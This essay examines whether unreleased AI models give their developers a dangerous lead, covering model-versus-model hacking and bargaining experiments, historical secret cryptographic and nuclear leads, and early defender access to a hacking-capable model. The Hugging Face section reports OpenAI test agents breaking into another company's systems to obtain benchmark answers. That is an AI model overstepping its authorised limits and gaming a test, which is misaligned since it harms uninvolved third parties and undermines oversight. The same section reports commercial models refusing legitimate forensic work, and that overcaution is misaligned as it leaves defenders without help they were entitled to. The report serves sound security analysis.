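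The state has powers no company can match, including the power to arrest people and close data centers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that these powers amount to a stable balance. The leading laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do and spend far more on it. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government budgeted about $3.3 billion for nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. The Commerce Department's rule showed that officials can still disrupt a leading company's plans very quickly, and can even decide which of its employees may use a model. But that rule covered models Anthropic had announced by name, and the department can't write such a rule for a model it doesn't know about.

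## Experiments that pit stronger AI against weaker AI

Regulators lose more by not knowing about a model if stronger models usually beat weaker ones. The objection to the optimists is based on the assumption that a model one generation ahead usually wins. Researchers have compared successive models on many hacking tests, but have rarely had a stronger model compete directly against a weaker one.

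### Single games and repeated attacks

Chess players use the Elo system to convert a difference in strength into a chance of winning. A player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Rating lead (d) | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

If one generation of AI were worth 200 Elo points, the older model would still score about 25% against the newer one, which gives it a real chance in any single contest.

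Attackers can usually try again after they fail. If a defender has a 98% chance of stopping each attempt to break into a network, the chance of stopping 100 independent attempts is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The attacker therefore has about an 87% chance of getting in.

This calculation treats each attempt as a fresh roll of the dice. Real defenses can break that independence, and so can the nature of the target:

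| Situation, with a 2% chance per attempt | Chance of a break-in within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 87% |
| The defender repairs the flaw after 20 attempts | 33% |
| Each attempt also has a 5% chance of detection, which ends the attack | 29% |
| A second, independent barrier stops 90% of the attacks that pass the first | 18% |
| The attack always works on 2% of networks and never on the rest | 2% |

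In the detection row, the attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being detected on each attempt, so it succeeds before being detected two times in seven. The second barrier helps this much only if it has different weaknesses from the first. If one stolen password opens both, the attacker's chance of success goes back to 87%.

If a better model doubles the attacker's success rate to 4% per attempt, the chance of a break-in rises from 87% to 98% against the network that never responds. Against the network with detection, it rises from 29% to 44%, or to 62% if the better model is also half as likely to set off an alarm. In this example, the better model helps the attacker most when the defender responds, and few hacking tests include a defender who does.

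### What one generation changed in hacking tests

The best-documented step between generations is from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave both models known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. The models had to turn these flaws into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more cases.

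Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash each could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. A crash at level 5 gives the attacker complete control over what the program does next. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Mythos, adds results from CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that require a model to reproduce flaws in real software. AISI's simulated company network supplies the last row:

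| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at level 5 | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym tasks solved | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in AISI's 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |

The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos appears modest or ninetyfold, depending on the row. It is barely visible on Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, because both models score at or near the maximum. Treating each CyberGym task as an opponent puts the two models about 150 Elo points apart, which would give Mythos an expected score of about 71% against Opus 4.6. But nobody could have predicted the Firefox result from that gap.

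The difference is largest on tasks the older model could barely do. A month before announcing Mythos, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was reassuring for defenders, but it was no longer true of Anthropic's best model one generation later. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared the models on about fifteen benchmarks and also found a major advance in writing exploits, which it treats as a separate skill from finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't train Mythos specifically for hacking, and that the general improvements that made it better at exploiting flaws also made it better at fixing them.

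Small differences between models matter more in long attacks. UC Today noted that Mythos scored about the same as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on AISI's easier isolated tasks. But in AISI's simulated attack, which takes a human expert an estimated 20 hours, the first version of Mythos that AISI tested finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished at all. This may be because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time completes the whole chain 19% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 52% of the time. Three successes against none in ten attempts each could still be luck, but Mythos also completed more steps on average.

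According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This was not a controlled experiment, and Mozilla's staff had more practice and may have put in more effort the second time. The ratio also depends on what one counts, since Carlini and colleagues mention sending Mozilla 112 genuine bugs that Opus 4.6 had found. On the other hand, Opus 4.6 had found some of the easier flaws before Mythos began searching.

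These results all come from testing each model alone. The software in Carlini's tests didn't change while the model worked on it. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI wouldn't say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of a one-generation lead, in which Mythos would attack a network while Opus 4.6 defended it.

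### Attackers and defenders in the same contest

The largest of the real contests between AI agents used the same model on both sides. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes, in which each team had to protect a vulnerable computer while attacking the other team's identical one. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so the study tests whether attack or defense is easier when the AI is equal. Defenders had full control of their own machine, and attackers started with only the other machine's address.

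Across the 46 team entries, defenders repaired at least one flaw 54.3% of the time, and attackers got into the opposing machine 28.3% of the time. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019). But some teams broke their own services, which in a hospital or a bank could do as much harm as an intruder. Only 23.9% of entries repaired a flaw and kept all their services running, and only 15.2% also kept attackers out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but with only 46 entries, the study could easily miss a real difference of 15 percentage points.

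Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. Of the 11 wins, only three came from capturing the opponent's secret files, and the other eight depended on which team had kept its services running. Elo counts a draw as half a point for each side, but a draw is a complete success for a defender who only wants to keep operating.

In one 20-minute match from the 2025 *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, GPT-5 played against alias1, a model from Alias Robotics, and very few attacks succeeded. A single short match between models of that period is weak evidence about models that can now work for a day or more.

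The closest thing to a test of unequal defenders is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026). They tested an attacker based on a frontier model on simulated networks, first without a defender and then with an AI one. In two scenarios, one with 6 computers and one with 30, the attacker captured every target when unopposed and none against the most effective defense. In a military intelligence exercise, it took over all 16 computers without a defender and none with one. In a business network, a defender slowed it by a factor of three and cut the number of computers it took over by 45%.

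Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then replaced the defender, Opus 4.6, with alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organization can run on its own machines. Alias2-mini was a very weak attacker and captured nothing in the scenarios where both models were tested. As a defender in those scenarios, it protected as many targets as Opus 4.6 and finished securing the machines in 3 to 5 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15. Much of this work consists of closing known weaknesses before the attacker reaches them, which a small model can do well.

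The smaller model failed to protect the business network. It detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it didn't replace the compromised passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 computers, the same number as with no defender. Detection helps only if the defender then makes the right decisions, and the stronger model seems to have been better at making them.

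Alias Robotics, whose staff helped run the 23 matches, makes alias2-mini and so has a commercial reason to want small defensive models to look good. Still, its staff reported the failure in detail, and it is plausible that a weaker model can match a stronger one at preparation and then lose to it once the situation starts to change.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

Negotiation experiments can measure in dollars how much a better model is worth. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had a budget of $100. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The two models belong to the same generation, so the experiment measures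 the effect of having a weaker model but not the effect of a release gap.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

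The participants barely noticed the difference, giving deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time. Small, repeated losses like these could go on for a long time in real markets, because nobody would see a reason to buy a better agent or complain about the other side's.

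Other experiments find that stronger agents bargain better, but how much better depends on the setting. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), six versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, bargained with one another and with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Larger versions got better deals as buyers and as sellers. But when the much older GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6% on the study's main measure of bargaining success.

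A more capable agent can increase the total gains from a negotiation as well as its own share. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts with incomplete information about each other. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. After subtracting the cost of delay, the agents realized only 66.2% of the possible gains, while perfectly rational bargainers would realize 96.4%. More capable models realized more of these gains and were less likely to accept a contract that left their own side worse off. A weaker party may therefore benefit from dealing with a capable agent that wastes less time, even if the weaker party gets a smaller share.

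### What can make up for a weaker model

A weaker model can partly compensate by trying more often. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 230 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. Running that many attempts is sometimes affordable. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand Mythos runs through OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug, cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

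Defenders can search their own code thousands of times, while an attacker who tries thousands of times on a live network is likely to set off alarms. Attackers can practice privately on open-source software, but not on a hospital's own setup. However, more computing doesn't help with a task the model can't do at all. AISI also found that recent models gain more from a larger computing budget than older ones do, so if both sides double their spending, the gap may grow. The developer of an unreleased model can also usually outspend everyone else.

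The results for alias2-mini suggest that knowing one's own system helps most before an attack. Information is less useful to an agent that can't use it to make good decisions. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in bargaining in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Agents that were told what the other side wanted understood it accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. The opening offers had more influence on the final agreement.

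A company can also give its model the source code of its own products, which outsiders often don't have. It has no such advantage with open-source software, which includes much of the internet's basic infrastructure. The advantage is also limited for closed-source software, since Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos could work out exploits for programs without seeing their source code.

Human experts can correct a model's mistakes, and defenders need them to check its findings and repair complicated systems. But a better model also gives attackers expertise they lack. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. AI can also beat experts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network of 8,000 computers in which a system of AI agents outperformed nine of ten human participants.

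Formally verified software could make the capability of an attacker's AI model matter much less. Developers write a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code meets a precise specification. If the proof rules out a type of flaw, even a more capable attacker can't find one. But the proof covers only the properties in the specification, and it relies on assumptions about the hardware and everything else the code depends on. It also won't stop an intruder who has an administrator's password.

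Programming languages that prevent common memory errors give a weaker guarantee. Mythos found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, even though the monitor was written in such a language. The flaw was in one of the few sections where the program has to bypass the language's protections to control hardware. Mythos could have used it to crash the host machine, but failed to build an exploit that took control. The protections reduced the damage, but a later model might be able to take control.

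### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a benchmark test. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and neither company had planned a contest. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the intrusion was the work of an internal research model that the company never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released to the public that month, played a smaller part. Hugging Face therefore faced an attacker that no outside defender had been able to study.

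| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by its test agents, and the staff on call let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
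| July 16 | Hugging Face, having detected and contained the intrusion earlier that week, announces it |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own test agents |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and then the public |

Owning the best model evidently doesn't help much if nobody is watching it closely. OpenAI had the stronger model, but it noticed the intrusion later than Hugging Face, the victim. On July 17, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the behavior, but these models were running without them.

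AI helped Hugging Face notice the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes language models that sort through security signals, several of which together revealed the intrusion. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, explains in an article for the training organization SANS that the early probes had each looked too minor to escalate. The intruders moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response could have been faster.

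Hugging Face then tried to use AI to reconstruct what the intruders had done. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of this work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally take days.

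A defender with a weaker model detected and removed a stronger attacker, but only after the attacker had got in. The agents obtained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Most of the intruders' roughly 17,600 actions failed, but the agents shared what they learned, so later attempts built on earlier ones. When attempts build on each other, the chance of success rises with each one, so the calculation that assumes independent attempts understates the danger.

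A malicious attacker with the agents' access could have destroyed data before anyone responded, so Hugging Face's recovery doesn't show that its defenses would hold against one. The agents were trying to get test answers, not do damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Forlini that whenever an agent issued a potentially destructive command to the cloud service, it only simulated the result.

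The incident also allows a rough comparison between the unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent running on Sol repeated one of the research model's break-ins on a different server but failed to reach more sensitive parts of the system. The research model found the main route and went much further. OpenAI says the two models are similar in size and that it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI didn't give both models the same number of attempts at the same task, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from ability.

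Safeguards on commercial models made the gap wider for Hugging Face than release dates alone would suggest, because they stopped its staff from using even the models they could buy. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded by calling for broad access to AI for every defender. Unrestricted access would also help attackers, and Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Anthropic had already begun exempting verified security professionals from some safeguards. Lee thinks defenders shouldn't rely on exemptions in an emergency, and should have an open-weight model tested and running before they need it.

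## Historical cases of secret technical leads

Hugging Face learned who had attacked it in little more than a week. In other cases of a secret technical lead, the side that was behind took years or even decades to find out. Many of these cases come from cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, because governments have long done unpublished research on it.

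### Public-key cryptography in Britain

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, which armies and banks often sent by courier. In January 1970, James Ellis, an engineer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in an internal report that they didn't need to share a secret key, because the receiver could publish something that let anyone encrypt a message but not decrypt it.

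Ellis had no practical way to do this. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in late 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes, which are very hard to recover from the product. His colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

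Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, with a method much like Williamson's. A year later, three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's system. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and three and a half years ahead on a working system. It shared the work with the US National Security Agency (NSA) but hardly used it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. GCHQ made the work public in December 1997, 21 years after Diffie and Hellman published.

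GCHQ's lead gave it almost no power, because it didn't see how valuable the invention would become. AI developers are unlikely to make that mistake, because their staff use their internal models every day. It is more worrying that outsiders had no idea they had ever been behind.

### A stronger standard without an explanation

IBM designed the cipher that the American government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and banks around the world came to rely on it. By 1974, IBM's designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker gets the target's system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If the cipher is weak, certain differences appear in the encrypted versions more often than they should, and these patterns reveal parts of the key. DES scrambles data with eight small lookup tables, and IBM chose tables that kept such patterns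 very faint.

Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained in 1994 why IBM had kept this secret. After discussions with the NSA, the company concluded that publishing the reasons for its design would reveal the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and would weaken the United States' advantage in cryptography. The lead ended after about 16 years, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. They later calculated that using it against DES would take about 2^47 chosen messages of eight bytes each, so the victim would have to encrypt about a million gigabytes for the attacker.

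DES therefore protected its users from an attack they had never heard of. Users of other ciphers had no such protection. The attack easily broke FEAL, a cipher that Japanese researchers published in 1987.

The NSA's motives were mixed. It helped protect DES from a clever shortcut, but it also pressed IBM to shorten the key, and they settled on 56 bits. That left DES open to anyone who could afford enough hardware. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another.

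Critics suspected for years that the lookup tables contained a back door. They were wrong, but they could not tell a secret improvement from a secret weakness. Their suspicion was also reasonable, given a later case involving another standard. In 2014, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards for cryptography, stopped recommending a random-number generator after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

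### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. After the bombing of Hiroshima, the weapon's existence was public, but the size of the American stockpile was a closely kept secret. The historian David Alan Rosenberg later showed that the stockpile held only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948.

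The United States used the atomic bomb twice against Japan within a month of the first test. After the war it proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms the Soviet Union rejected. Some prominent people called for a preventive war, but no president started one. The American monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States responded with an airlift and sent bombers to Britain. The bombers were of a type known for carrying atomic bombs. These particular planes couldn't carry them, but secrecy about American forces helped the United States look stronger than it was.

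Historians disagree about why the United States didn't do more with its nuclear monopoly. The shortage of bombs mattered, as did the large Soviet army in Europe and a public that was tired of war. The shortage is the least reassuring explanation for AI, because the United States needed years to build a few dozen bombs, while a developer with enough chips can start thousands of copies of a new model at once.

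Spies helped end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, passed its design to the Soviet Union, whose first device was close to a copy. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the next month, so the United States had overestimated its remaining lead by almost four years.

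### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a program the NSA wrote to exploit a flaw in an old file-sharing protocol in Microsoft Windows. It let the agency take over computers without their users clicking on anything. According to The Washington Post, the NSA used it to gather intelligence for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. The agency told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools.

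| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers begins to publish stolen NSA tools |
| January 2017 | The US government's computer emergency team advises everyone to switch off the old protocol |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| April 14, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12, 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In England it disrupted about a third of the public health service's trusts, which run hospitals and ambulances, and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. A patch had been available for 59 days by then. The January advice had given defenders even longer, and although it didn't describe the flaw, anyone who followed it would have been safe. Slow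 patching was still a problem in 2026.

The NSA didn't intend any of this, but those harmed by its lead were mostly hospitals and companies with no part in its spying. Others may also have obtained some of its tools before the leak, since using a secret weapon can teach others how it works. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of related NSA tools since March 2016, and suggested that the group might have reconstructed them after seeing the NSA use them.

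### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, and limited access to the findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has said whether the weaknesses break the affected standards or only undermine some of the mathematical assumptions behind them.

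The length of this lead is therefore unknown. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October. If the discoveries prompted that pause, the government knew about them for a month or two before the public first heard of them on December 2.

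A few others learned the secret too. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the United States had informed the agency through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that the company had received a briefing but couldn't share the details (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main types of public-key cryptography now in use.

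Governments told people to act without explaining why. On December 2, the NSA and two other American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat." The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These algorithms are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics, so the secret weaknesses don't affect them. Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). In Britain, the NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems have until the end of 2030.

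Defenders could do a lot with the NSA's advice. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to list the encryption methods they use, remove the unapproved ones and switch to the post-quantum standards. Some systems can't be upgraded yet, and until then they can use stronger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates would get it without doing anything.

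Without the details, though, defenders couldn't be sure what to replace first. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the NSA's choice of algorithms that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the NSA had recommended the same larger curves and RSA keys before. Hurst added that nobody needs to settle this to know what to do. That is true for an organization that can upgrade everything, but one with old equipment and a small budget has to choose what to upgrade first. Upgrading also can't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, and the NSA warned that they are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

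Outsiders can get a hint about the danger from the companies' own plans. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for upgrading their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, more than three years before Britain's deadline. They may be able to upgrade faster than a hospital or a ministry. The NCSC also knows about the discovery and didn't change its timetable, so their earlier deadline doesn't prove that the companies are more alarmed.

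Secrecy also caused problems. Johnson describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) thinks the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. People have less reason to suspect a civilian standards body of wanting to keep a weakness for itself.

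Anthropic had handled another discovery much more openly that same week. On November 30, it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards, after showing the results to outside cryptographers and the government. The attack had no practical use, so publishing it did not help criminals. It was a reminder that the new standards could have flaws too.

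According to Reuters, the NSA is considering requiring AI companies to show it any important code-breaking results before anyone else, and requiring people who do sensitive work to hold American security clearances. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. But in their joint statement, both companies pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep a monopoly on mathematics.

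History mostly supports Soghoian, but some cryptographic secrets lasted for years, and a 16-year lead is long for an intelligence agency. AI will probably shorten such leads. Two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months, though they haven't said whether these were the same ones. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a two-month pause would use up two-thirds of the lead, provided that Chinese researchers are looking for the same flaws.

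The NSA breaks codes, so seeing results first would also give it time to exploit a flaw before anyone repaired it, as it did with EternalBlue. This time, however, the government published a warning, and the companies had reported their findings when they could have kept them secret. Both companies are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This should slow criminals, but it could make it harder for independent cryptographers to check the systems everyone depends on, much as safeguards hindered Hugging Face.

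### Why some leads were more dangerous than others

The five leads differed in how easily the holder could use them in secret, what defenders could do with a warning, and what the holder wanted:

| Lead | Length | Could the holder use it in secret? | Would a warning alone help others? | What the holder wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 3.5 to 6 years | Yes, but GCHQ hardly used it | There was no threat to warn about | Secure communications |
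| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Yes, against other ciphers | A little, since designers would have known to look for an attack | A secure standard and an edge in code-breaking |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 years | No | A little, since there was almost no defense | Victory over Japan, then influence over the Soviet Union |
| EternalBlue | More than 5 years | Yes | Yes, for those who switched off the old protocol | Intelligence |
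| Cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 | Unknown | Probably, if the attacks are practical | Yes, because replacements existed | The companies reported them, and the NSA wants to see future findings first |

Of these differences, secret use matters most to the balance-of-power argument. Dropping the bomb on Hiroshima revealed it to the world, and Stalin sped up the Soviet nuclear program within weeks. The NSA could use EternalBlue without alerting Microsoft to the flaw it exploited, so Microsoft couldn't repair it. An unreleased AI model is more like EternalBlue in this respect. Its owner can use it for hacking, planning or research, and outsiders would see only the results, which might look like the work of skilled humans. Heavy use would still carry some risk of exposure, as may have happened to the NSA.

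A warning helps when a defense already exists. Cryptographers had spent years preparing the post-quantum standards for a different threat, so in December 2026 organizations could start replacing vulnerable systems without knowing what was wrong with them. If an unreleased model found a new method of persuasion or a new kind of pathogen, a warning without details might only frighten people. This favors general defenses such as Buterin's air filters, which people can install in advance.

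None of these holders used its secret to take over a country, but this is only modest evidence that a company with a secret AI lead would be equally restrained. The holders had other goals, and of these leads, only the bomb could have given its holder control of a country. A model that was better at hacking, persuasion and AI research would have many more uses than any of these secrets. Historical leads also lasted longer than AI developers' leads seem to, but progress in AI is much faster. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double more than eleven times during a lead of three and a half years.

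### What a different choice of cases would suggest

Five cases are too few to show how often secret leads cause harm, and these five resemble one another. Four involve cryptography or hacking, at least four involve the NSA, and all the holders are American or British. The cases also exclude every lead that is still secret, including any used so well that nobody found out, so known cases probably make secret leads look less useful than they are.

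Two other well-known cases would make the record look worse for the weaker side. During the Second World War, Britain read large numbers of German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine and used them to fight the war, without Germany realizing how badly its codes had failed. Britain kept this secret until the 1970s. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. They rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

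## Results of early access for cyber defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. It kept the model off the market but offered it to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Britain and the CIA, by contrast, had kept their leads secret and used them against people who didn't know they were behind. Early access should have its best chance of restoring the balance in software, where defenders have the advantage of owning the code.

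### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7 with 11 outside companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos, for about 50 partners in all. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks, having gotten access less than six weeks after most of Anthropic's staff.

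About 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries joined in June. Many of them run power, water, healthcare or communications systems. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet the company's security requirements.

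Anthropic predicted at the time that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, defenders had until some time between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI had matched Mythos before the prediction, but released GPT-5.5 with safeguards that made it harder for criminals to use.

Models without effective safeguards seem most likely to come from open-weight developers, many of them Chinese. The think tank ORF Middle East cites an American government estimate that DeepSeek's V4, released in April, was about eight months behind the US frontier. At that lag, an open-weight model would match Mythos around December 2026, though it could come sooner, judging by GLM-5.2's benchmark scores.

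### From candidate flaws to repairs

In May, Anthropic published a count of what Mythos had found in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse:

| Step, as of May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that Mythos rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
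| Checked flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine and use them to pass off a fake site as a bank's.

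The model did well at the first few steps. About 91% of the checked flaws were real, although only 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated. The steepest drops come at the steps that people have to do. People had checked 28% of the high or critical candidates, and maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported. The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without checking, so the last two rows are not strictly a subset of the rows above.

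After Mythos finds a flaw, someone at Anthropic or at one of six outside security firms reproduces it, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it. Mythos made flaws far easier to find without increasing the number of maintainers available to fix them. Maintainers were already dealing with many low-quality reports that other people had produced with AI, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

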